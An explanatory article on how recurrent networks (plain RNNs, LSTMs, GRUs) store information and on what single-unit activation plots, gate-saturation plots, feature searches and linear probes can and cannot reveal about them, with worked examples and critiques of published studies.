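# What single-unit plots and low-dimensional projections can and cannot show about recurrent networks

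## Recurrent networks and their hidden states

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries information forward in a vector of numbers, its hidden state. The sequence may be the characters of a text, the frames of a speech recording or the readings of a sensor. At each step, the network combines the new element with the previous hidden state to produce a new hidden state, from which it computes its output. In the basic design, only the hidden state carries information from earlier steps. If a text-predicting network correctly closes a bracket that opened eighty characters earlier, the hidden state held some trace of the open bracket at every step in between.

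The hidden state vector usually has hundreds of entries or more, and training sets the weights that produce them, so nobody knows in advance which entries hold a trace of earlier text. To find it, researchers plot one entry along the text, search all the entries for one that tracks some feature, or project the whole vector onto a plane. All of these methods leave out most of the state, so it is hard to know whether they show the part the network uses. That depends a good deal on the network's equations, which determine where it can store a value and what can read that value.

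### The update equations

Every recurrent network has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that step, and $F$ is a function with the same weights at every step. A *unit* is one coordinate of the state. Papers also call it a neuron or a cell, and usage is loose enough to cause mistakes. For example, *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), a paper on a tool for viewing these networks, uses "hidden state" both for a single coordinate and for the separate memory vector described below.

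The *readout* is the set of weights that turns the hidden state into output, $y_t = W_y h_t + b_y$. In a language model, $y_t$ has one entry for each possible next word or character. The softmax function converts these entries to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the results by their sum.

Many current models fit the general form, though few resemble the recurrent networks of ten years ago. Those older networks were used for speech recognition, machine translation, handwriting and language modelling, and engineers still study them for modelling physical systems from measurements (*Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, 2026). A newer family of language models, which includes the state-space model Mamba, replaces attention (the comparison of each word with all earlier ones) with a compressed recurrent state (*Attention, Dynamic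 Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*, 2026). In several of these successors, the state is a matrix rather than a vector (*Challenging Quadratic Attention*, 2025). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents an open model of 550 billion parameters that mixes Mamba-2 layers with attention. Looped transformers use recurrence differently, by passing the same word through the same layers several times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes one that runs its middle layers three times per token, and Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, covers another from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reported that part of OpenAI's Astra also works this way.

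Most of the research on single-unit plots, however, concerns three older designs. The plain recurrent network is the simplest:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

The matrix $W_h$ holds the recurrent weights. Its entry in row $j$, column $k$ sets how strongly the old value of unit $k$ affects the new value of unit $j$. The matrix $W_x$ does the same for the inputs, and $b$ is a vector of constants. The hyperbolic tangent acts on each unit separately and keeps its value between −1 and 1.

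This equation has no mechanism for keeping a stored value constant. If a single unit feeds back to itself with weight 0.9, and we ignore the squashing, its original value is multiplied by $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, after 50 steps. With weight 1.1, the factor is about 117. The same problem affects training, which traces errors backward through the same multiplications, so the error signal either shrinks toward zero or grows uncontrollably.

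The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, deals with this by adding a second vector, the *cell state* $c_t$, and three *gates*. In the notation of *Accelerating Recurrent Neural Networks for Gravitational Wave Experiments* (2021):

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o) \\
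g_t &= \tanh(W_g[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_g) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The brackets join the input and the previous hidden state into one long vector. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so every unit has its own three gate values at every step. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell value stays (despite the name, a value near 1 means keep). The candidate $g_t$ is a proposed new value, which the plain network would use as its whole update, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it is added to the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. Because the cell state changes by addition, the training signal can travel back over many steps as long as the forget gate stays near 1.

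An LSTM layer with $n$ units and $m$ inputs has $4(n^2 + nm + n)$ parameters, four times as many as the plain network, according to *Gate-Variants of Gated Recurrent Unit (GRU) Neural Networks* (2017). *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015), the most-cited study of single units, included a one-layer LSTM with 512 units that processed *War and Peace* one character at a time, from an alphabet of 87. The formula gives about 1.23 million parameters for this layer, and the readout adds about 45,000.

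The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2014, makes do with two gates and no separate cell state. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) gives it in this form, with the candidate $\tilde h_t$ written out separately here:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + R_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + R_h(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h) \\
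h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ act on the input and the matrices $R$ on the previous hidden state. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. The update gate $z_t$ sets how far each unit moves from its old value toward the candidate, so $z_t = 0$ keeps the old value and $z_t = 1$ replaces it. Some papers, including *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, reverse the roles of 0 and 1, so interpreting a plot of GRU gates requires knowing which convention it follows.

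GRU and LSTM units differ in whether their values stay bounded, which matters a lot for plots. A GRU unit is always a weighted average of its old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so if it starts in that range it stays there. An LSTM's forget and input gates are independent, so when both gates and the candidate are near 1, the cell grows by about one at every step. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) accordingly compares cell states to counters. But the hidden state contains only $\tanh(c_t)$, which is 0.995 when the count is 3 and 0.999 when it is 4, so a plot of the hidden state would show this counter as a nearly flat line.

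The gates improve prediction. Karpathy and colleagues trained all three designs at matched parameter counts. On *War and Peace*, at the largest size they ran for all three, the best LSTM reached a test loss of 1.137 (lower is better), the best GRU 1.138 and the best plain network 1.239.

### One LSTM unit over four steps

Suppose an LSTM reads text one word or punctuation mark at a time, and one of its units records whether a quotation is open. The input is an opening quotation mark, the word "Stop", an exclamation mark and a closing quotation mark. The cell starts with a leftover value of 0.20. The gate values below are invented, but the last two columns are calculated from them with the equations.

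| Step | Input | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $o$ | Cell state $c$ | Hidden state $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opening mark | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.035 |
| 2 | Stop | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.848 | 0.034 |
| 3 | ! | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.651 |
| 4 | closing mark | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.052 | 0.049 |

At step 1 the forget gate removes most of the old cell value and the input gate admits most of the candidate: $0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.875$. At step 2 the cell keeps most of its value, because the input gate is nearly shut and the candidate of −0.50 adds only −0.01. At step 3 the cell barely changes, but the output gate opens and the hidden state jumps to 0.651, just when the network has to predict whether a closing mark comes next. The unit then clears its cell at step 4.

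In the last column, the hidden state is about equally low at steps 1, 2 and 4, although the quotation is open at two of those steps and closed at the other. Someone who plotted $h$ would conclude that the unit responds to exclamation marks, whereas the cell state correctly shows whether the quotation is open. This can also happen outside our made-up example, since Karpathy and colleagues found no unit in their trained LSTMs whose output gate stayed consistently open or consistently shut, and Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than hidden states. But the readout and the next step's gates all use the hidden state, so while the output gate is shut, the stored value has almost no effect outside its own cell.

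How long a cell retains a value depends steeply on its forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.98 and nothing new is added to the cell, half of the value is gone after 34 steps. At 0.9 that takes fewer than seven steps, and at 0.999 almost 700. Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as saturated when it was above 0.9, and reported several cells whose forget gates were saturated nearly all the time, which they called nearly perfect integrators. The threshold is loose for that conclusion, because a cell that meets it could retain a value for only a few characters or for several pages.

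They also found that the first layer of their GRUs, which had up to three stacked layers, hardly used its previous hidden state. A plot of a unit in such a layer mostly reflects the current character, even if it looks like memory.

### Units, directions and codes

A *direction* is a weighted combination of units, read by computing $w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$ for some fixed weights $w$. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. A *local code* represents a piece of information in one unit or very few, while a *distributed code* represents it in the joint pattern of many units.

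Two units are enough to see the difference. Suppose a network has to keep track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural and whether a quotation is open, and its state takes these four values:

| Subject | Quotation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | open | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| singular | closed | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| plural | open | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
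| plural | closed | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Unit 1 alone cannot reliably separate singular from plural. Its values run singular, plural, singular, plural from high to low, so no cut-off gets more than three of the four cases right. Unit 2 does no better. The sum of the two units is right in all four cases, and their difference gives the quotation just as cleanly, so both facts are fully present in the state although neither is in a single unit. A plot of unit 1 would still seem to show number, because its average is higher for singular subjects, and someone scrolling through hundreds of such plots might well pick it out.

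The readout works equally well with either kind of code. Each row of $W_y$ is a direction, and weights of (1, 1) extract the subject's number here as easily as (1, 0) would extract it from a dedicated unit. The order of the units is also arbitrary, as Strobelt and colleagues note, so two units are not related just because their rows are adjacent in a heatmap of the state.

Single units are distinctive because squashing and gating act on each unit separately. An LSTM cell has its own forget gate, so it can hold its value while its neighbours change, whereas a sum spread over twenty cells survives only if their forget gates together preserve it or new writing makes up the loss. This is a reason to expect some local codes in gated networks, especially for information that must last, but it isn't a guarantee. Karpathy and colleagues point out that weights can be written by hand to make one LSTM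 cell track quotation marks, but that ordinary training might never find them.

### What an explanation has to supply

To give "are" a higher probability than "is" in the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a network that predicts the next word must retain the information that "keys" is plural after it processes "cabinet". An explanation of how it does this needs four parts.

An account of what a hidden state stores has to specify the exact variable, the unit or direction that carries it, and a rule for reading it that also works on new sentences. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, "the subject is plural" and "the latest noun was plural" are both true at "keys", but only the first is true at "cabinet". A plot can't distinguish these two variables if its sentences have no second noun that differs in number from the subject.

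It has to show how inputs change the stored value. "Keys" must set that value, and "cabinet", though also a noun, must not change it.

It also matters how long the value lasts and what ends it. A trace that fades after five words would last long enough for this sentence but not for a longer one.

Last, it has to show how the output uses the value. The equations are exact here. If $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the readout's rows for the two words, then

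$$\log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})} = (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) \cdot h_t + \text{constant}$$

Only the component of the hidden state along $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ affects this choice. A number signal at right angles to that direction might be visible in a plot but not affect the verb at this step, though it could still act later through the recurrent weights.

Any picture of a recurrent network can be judged by these four demands, and a good picture may meet one without settling the other three. For example, a unit that is active between quotation marks is evidence about what the network stores, but weak evidence about whether the network uses that information.

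In a single LSTM unit, $i$ and $g$ control writing, $f$ controls how long the unit holds a value, and $o$ and the readout control how that value is used. These roles don't fully explain the unit's behavior, because each gate value depends on the whole previous hidden state. In the 512-unit *War and Peace* network, one unit's forget gate depends on 512 recurrent weights, 87 input weights and a constant. Explaining why the unit holds its value therefore requires examining all the others, unless only a few of those 600 numbers turn out to matter.

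## Plotting one unit's activation along a text

To plot a unit, a researcher runs the trained network over a text, records the unit's activation after each character and colours the character accordingly. If the unit tracks quotations, the text between quotation marks appears in one colour and the rest in another. The text should be held out from training, because a unit may respond to a passage that the network has memorised. The run should ideally start a few hundred characters before the displayed excerpt, because the network's state begins at zero and a unit that changes slowly needs time to reach the values it would have in the middle of a book.

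The colour of each character shows the unit's state after the network has processed that character, when the network predicts the next one. An ideal quotation unit therefore turns on at the opening mark and off at the closing mark. If the plotting code shifts the colours one position earlier, the unit will seem to switch just before each mark.

### Choosing the quantity

An LSTM unit has several values that one could plot, and each can hide something.

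| Quantity | Range | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state $c$ | unlimited | the stored value | small changes, if a few large values stretch the colour scale |
| $\tanh(c)$ | −1 to 1 | the stored value after squashing | differences between large values |
| Hidden state $h$ | −1 to 1 | what the readout and the next step's gates receive | a stored value behind a shut output gate |
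| A gate | 0 to 1 | when the unit keeps, writes or reveals | what the stored value is |

As in the four-step example above, a unit can look inactive in a plot of $h$ while its cell stores a value, because the output gate is nearly shut. With a cell value of 2 and an output gate of 0.05, the hidden value is only about 0.05. Plotting $c$, $h$ and the output gate in three rows under the same text avoids this confusion. A GRU has no separate cell, so it doesn't have this problem.

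Published plots don't all show the same quantity. Karpathy and colleagues coloured $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. In his May 2015 blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy coloured the hidden state instead, at least in the pictures whose scale the post explains. One of those pictures shows a unit that is active inside web addresses and inactive outside them. Karpathy suggested that the network probably uses the unit to keep track of whether it is inside an address. That may be right, but a hidden-state plot can't show whether, at the end of the address, the cell lost its value or the output gate just closed.

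### Units for quotations, line length and indentation

Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level models on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and on the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million), then examined units in the best LSTM for each. In the *War and Peace* network, one unit started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the line break. Another turned on inside quotations. In the Linux network, some units turned on inside the parentheses after an "if", or inside comments and strings, and one unit's activation rose as the indentation got deeper. Karpathy and colleagues knew of no earlier work that showed such units in a network trained on real text.

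The quotation unit was the most striking, because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters although training unrolled the network for only 100 steps. The error signal travels back only as far as the network is unrolled, so an error at the end of that quotation could not have directly adjusted what the network did at the opening mark. The authors hypothesised that the unit developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. The LSTM equations make this plausible, since they compute the forget gate the same way at every step and set no limit at 100. But the gate has to stay very close to 1. If the network writes nothing new to the cell, keeping half of a value for 230 characters takes a forget gate of about 0.997.

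The network's predictions also show that it retains information over long distances. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous 20. Line breaks in their copy of *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM was clearly better at predicting them. On the kernel code, the LSTM was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back. Its advantage grew as that distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly declined. These results are good evidence that the network keeps track of line position and open braces somewhere in its state. They don't show that the plotted units hold that information, and Karpathy and colleagues did not alter the line-length unit to see whether the line-break predictions got worse.

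Karpathy chose four of the units pictured in the blog post, all from a network trained on Wikipedia, because he found them interesting or interpretable, and he added that "many also aren't". He called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is "largely distributed". He estimated that about 5% of units had learned something interpretable, but he gave no criterion for that count. In a layer of 512 units, that is about 26, which leaves about 486 without a description.

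Even a clear plot can show when a unit's activation changes without showing how the network computes the change. One of the Wikipedia units turned on inside double square brackets, but only after the second bracket. The network must have kept track of the first one, and Karpathy suggested that a different unit probably did this.

### How often each gate is open

Gate-saturation plots show every unit in a layer, so the researcher doesn't choose which units to present. Karpathy and colleagues called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They plotted each gate as a point, with the fraction of time it was right-saturated on one axis and the fraction of time it was left-saturated on the other. A gate that is almost always open appears near the far end of the first axis, one that is almost always shut appears near the far end of the second,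 and one that usually takes middling values appears near the origin.

The plots showed some forget gates that were almost always open but none that were consistently shut, so no LSTM unit discarded its old value at every step. Gates in the upper two layers mostly stayed near 0 or 1, while those in the first layer hovered in between. The researchers found this difference between layers in all their models and could not explain it.

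The measurements in "Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" don't fully support its conclusion that the GRU's first layer barely used its previous state. The paper based this conclusion on reset gates that were almost never above 0.9 and update gates that were rarely below 0.1. But a unit whose update gate stayed at 0.15, above the 0.1 threshold, would still keep 85% of its old value at each step, and about half after four characters. A histogram of the gate values would distinguish this short memory from no memory.

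Saturation plots also don't show when a gate saturates. A forget gate that shuts 2% of the time would appear in the same place on the plot whether it shut at every closing quotation mark or at unrelated points in the text. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) applied the method to a GRU and found some units that acted as memory much of the time, and one whose activation seemed to depend on the length of the expression it was processing. The paper described such results as "not easy to interpret".

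### Heatmaps of negation and intensification

A plot can also show every unit for only a few phrases. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs with only 60 hidden units to classify the sentiment of phrases and sentences. They drew the final vector for each phrase as a row of 60 coloured bars and compared phrases with and without a modifier.

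"A lot", "so much" and "incredibly" strengthened the values of a few units. Negation consistently reversed some units, but the authors judged the patterns "not as clear". "Not bad" looked more like the negative phrases than the positive ones, so the network had not learned to apply one fixed change for "not".

They also plotted the state word by word for two sentences with "though" in the middle, one ending in "interesting" and the other in "boring". Many units stayed near zero throughout, and the two states differed in only a few places. The difference shrank at the last words. They took this as a sign that the two clauses compete and the stronger one dominates. They described the marking of negation and quantity as surprisingly localist, meaning that it occurred in particular units.

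A handful of phrases can't show that particular units respond consistently to a modifier. If a modifier strengthened or weakened each of the 60 values at random, an average of seven or eight would still get stronger in all three phrases of a set. A convincing test would choose the units on one set of phrases and count how often the same units change on another. Li and colleagues also left open how "not" produces the reversal and whether the classifier depends on the units they highlighted. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) addressed the second question by deleting dimensions and hidden units and measuring the effect on the model's decisions.

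### Attractive units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that pictures of single units encourage unwarranted assumptions that the picture is typical of the unit, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. They warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like a Rorschach test. They advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

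The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte made a similar point in 2015 when he wrote that hand-picked units "may be the exception rather than the rule" (quoted in *Don't trust your eyes*, 2023). This seems true of recurrent networks. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) notes that most units have no clear interpretation, which is consistent with Karpathy's 5%.

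Choosing from hundreds of units also produces false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "responsive" spots in the salmon's brain because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where some components of the activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% significance level. In a layer of 512 units, about 26 would pass that test for any given feature even if none were related to it.

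A correction for multiple comparisons removes effects that could easily arise by chance, but not those that are well above chance and no larger than in an untrained network. An untrained LSTM's state also depends on its recent input, so some of its units will change at quotation marks. Researchers can address this by searching an untrained network of the same design in the same way and printing its best unit next to the trained network's best unit. Reporting how many units they looked at and including a few drawn at random also helps.

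This objection is weak against the quotation unit of Karpathy and colleagues, because a unit is unlikely to stay on for 230 characters and switch off at the right mark by chance. It is stronger against units with vague descriptions, such as "responds to formal language", because almost any text can seem to confirm such a description.

### Too few excerpts

A printed excerpt of 300 characters is a thousandth of the test set that Karpathy and colleagues used. The excerpt, or even the whole corpus, may be unusual.

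Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this in BERT, a transformer rather than a recurrent network. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated each unit they examined. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents or business cards. Across four collections, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

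As a control, they also had annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for randomly chosen units and in 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were not imaginary. But the annotators both found one in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions. Finding a pattern in a unit's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the unit is special, at least in BERT's final layer.

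Newer work has the same weakness. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) notes that analyses of neuron groups typically use small, hand-picked sets of prompts. The groups found in its larger-scale search covered a substantial fraction of prompts but left many unexplained.

To check whether a unit tracks quotations, one can mark every quotation in the test set automatically, choose an activation threshold using half of the text, and measure how often the unit is on inside and outside quotations in the other half. Displayed excerpts should cover the unit's whole range of values, include its errors, and come from more than one corpus. Software can score every unit this way at once.

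### Colour scales

The choice of colour scale can hide differences in a unit's activation or exaggerate them. If a cell stores indentation depth as the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, a fixed scale based on $\tanh(c)$ compresses the higher values, as it would for the counter described earlier, and gives the two deepest levels the same colour. If the software instead stretches each unit's own range over the whole palette, a unit that moves between 0.50 and 0.52 will appear to vary as much as one that moves between −1 and 1. A curve of the raw values with a labelled axis reveals both errors.

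The sign of an LSTM unit's activation is also arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of the unit's candidate weights and of every weight applied to its hidden value, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but red and blue swap in the plot. Blue therefore doesn't mean "present", and a unit at −0.9 inside quotations can carry as much information as one at +0.9.

### Features that coincide in the text

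The hardest error to see is a correct pattern with the wrong name. Suppose a unit is on throughout a short quotation. It may track whether a quotation is open, but it may also just respond for 40 characters after any quotation mark, or react to conversational wording. These explanations make the same prediction for short quotations and different predictions elsewhere:

| Place in the text | Quotation open | Within 40 characters after a mark | Conversational wording |
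|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters into a quotation | on | on | on |
| 100 characters into a long quotation | on | off | on |
| 10 characters after a closing mark | off | on | off |
| Inside the same dialogue with all marks deleted | off | off | on |

The 230-character quotation in the plot by Karpathy and colleagues rules out the 40-character explanation, but the unit could still be responding to conversational wording. Deleting the quotation marks and running the text again would test this. In the many plain-text files that use the same straight mark at both ends of a quotation, deleting only the opening mark is an even better test. A unit that tracks open quotations should then stay off during the speech and turn on in the narration after it, because the closing mark is now in the position of an opening one.

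The line-length unit has a similar problem. If every line is about 70 characters long, the characters since the last break and those left before the next add up to about 70, so a unit that tracks either count will seem to track both. Rewrapping the text at other widths separates them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer, and prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They found separate representations of the current count, the line width and the characters remaining.

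The count was spread over ten features in a six-dimensional subspace. These features are directions that an automatic method extracted from the model's activations. A linear probe, which reads a single direction, still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect), so a close fit to one direction did not mean that the model stored the count along one line. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell many of the relevant features apart by browsing the texts that activated them. The features' roles became clear only on the synthetic text.

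Synthetic text can also supply an exact answer for every character. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings of parentheses nested up to four deep, with digits that had to match the current depth, and saw its states change mostly at the parentheses. This is a good test of a plotting method, but it can't confirm an interpretation of a unit in another network, so the altered texts should go through the network that contains that unit.

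### Correlation without use

A unit may track a feature perfectly and have no effect on the output. For a unit in the top layer, the formula given earlier for "are" and "is" gives the direct effect on the choice between any two characters. If the unit's readout weights for the two differ by 0.3 and its hidden value is 0.9, it multiplies the odds of one character over the other by 1.31. At a hidden value of 0.05, it multiplies them by only 1.015, a negligible effect.

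Derivatives, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in the input, can also mislead. Li and colleagues calculated them for each word in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain recurrent network, the derivatives were large only for words in the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause.

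A more direct way to test whether the network uses a unit is to ablate it, by fixing it at a constant and running the network again. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" from an LSTM had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. The effect of ablation can also change during training. In a small line-breaking transformer, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found that removing the character-count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage later.

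Recent work on quotation marks shows how a picture and a test can support each other. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained models on Python code with most of their weights set to zero, then pruned away everything that one task did not need. Twelve nodes and nine connections, including a "quote detector" and a "quote type classifier", were enough to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The paper labels its pictured examples as cherry-picked, but this does little harm because the pruned circuit performs the task almost perfectly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed up on the circuit. It identified one neuron that fires on double quotes and another that fires on single quotes, and scored its descriptions of individual weights numerically.

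Those models were unusually easy to read because sparse weights force a computation into few parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a language model without that constraint, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control subject–verb agreement. That is a small share of the model, but a plot of any one of those neurons would leave out the rest of the circuit.

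## Searching for the unit that tracks a feature

Instead of scrolling through activation plots and naming the patterns they notice, researchers can start with a feature and search for units that track it. They choose the feature, such as noun phrases, negation or positive reviews, and software compares every unit with it and returns the best matches. This depends less on the researcher's ability to spot patterns, but the search always returns a best match, even if no unit tracks the feature.

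### Searching with a phrase

With LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues' viewing tool, a user can search for units from a single example. The user highlights a phrase and sets a threshold $\ell$, and the tool selects the units with values at or above $\ell$ on every word of the phrase. The user can also require these units to be below $\ell$ on the word before the phrase, the word after it, or both. For "a little prince", this extra condition removes units that are high throughout the sentence and keeps those that switch on and off with the phrase.

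The tool then searches for other stretches of text where the same units are on. It ranks each stretch by $|S_1 \cap S_2|$, the number of units in both the selected set $S_1$ and the set $S_2$ of units that are on throughout that stretch. If two stretches tie, the one with fewer additional units on ranks higher. The user sees the top 50 and judges what they have in common with the original phrase.

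Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches they show were noun phrases, beginning with different words. Selecting text that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases. They point out that the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis, so they separately computed the set of active units for every multi-word phrase in an annotated corpus. A projection of these on/off patterns largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases. This is much better evidence than the 50 best matches, because it includes the phrases that match badly.

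This evidence is about sets of units, though. In networks trained on text, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. They had more success with an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some units turned on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved.

The threshold also misses units whose activation drops inside noun phrases, even though the sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary. Repeating the search with all signs reversed would find these units.

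### Searching with words

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, present a tool called RNNVis that measures how much each word changes each unit. For an LSTM, the *expected response* of unit $j$ to word $w$ is the average change in its cell value over all $N_w$ occurrences of the word:

$$\hat s_j(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{t:\,w_t = w}\left(c_{t,j} - c_{t-1,j}\right)$$

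For plain networks and GRUs, RNNVis uses $h$ instead of $c$. It describes each unit by the words that produce the largest responses, positive or negative. Because there may be hundreds of units and thousands of words, it also clusters both at once, linking each group of words to the group of units it affects most.

In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, this produced one cluster containing prepositions such as "with" and "by" and another containing "would", "could" and "should". Two units responded with opposite signs to verbs such as "buy" and "sell". The tool also exposed a fault in a 50-unit GRU that classified Yelp reviews. "Bad" and "worst" were missing from the cluster of negative words, and the researchers traced this to training data with about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy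 rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

Averaging over occurrences removes the context, which is a serious limitation for units that act as memory. Suppose a text uses the same straight mark to open and close quotations, and a quotation unit rises by 0.9 at each opening mark and falls by 0.9 at each closing mark. Its expected response to the mark is zero, so RNNVis would show the unit as unresponsive to the one character that controls it.

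Ming and colleagues found that a typical word changed almost every unit and that a unit could respond strongly to many words, so they describe the information as highly distributed.

### Ranking units with labelled text

If every word or text has a label, the simplest search computes each unit's correlation with the label. Because this method tests units one at a time, it can underestimate how well a distributed code tracks the label. In the earlier example of two units that jointly store the subject's number, each unit has a correlation of only 0.6 with number, but their sum has a correlation of 1.

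A probe considers all the units together. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, recorded the activations of LSTM translation and language models for each word, then trained a linear classifier to predict properties such as the word's part of speech. The classifier minimises

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

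where $z_i$ is the vector of activations for word $i$, $l_i$ is its label and $\theta$ contains the classifier's weights. The units with the largest absolute weights go to the top of the ranking. The $\lambda_1$ term, known as an L1 penalty, pushes weights to zero. Used alone, it tends to keep one unit from a group that carries the same information and drop the rest, which makes a distributed code look local. The $\lambda_2$ term counteracts this by spreading weight over correlated units.

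Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking by keeping only some of the units. These are their accuracies for English parts of speech in the translation model:

| Units kept | Others set to zero, same classifier | Classifier retrained on the kept units |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The last column shows that even the lowest-ranked units carry a lot of information about parts of speech, so the ranking is less decisive than the middle column suggests. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, without any network, is right 91.6% of the time, so a classifier can do well on units that only encode which word the network has just processed.

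Dalvi and colleagues counted how many units made up a quarter of the total weight for each property. A couple of units were enough for names of months, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen. The words that most activated the main unit for months included "August", "July" and "January", but also "presidential".

A unit can have a large probe weight without tracking the feature. Suppose unit A equals the feature plus some unrelated fluctuation, and unit B equals the fluctuation alone. A probe can recover the feature exactly as A − B, so it gives both units equally large weights, even though B is uncorrelated with the feature. Weights also depend on scale. A unit that varies by 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that varies by 1 to have the same effect, so researchers should rescale the units to equal variance before comparing weights.

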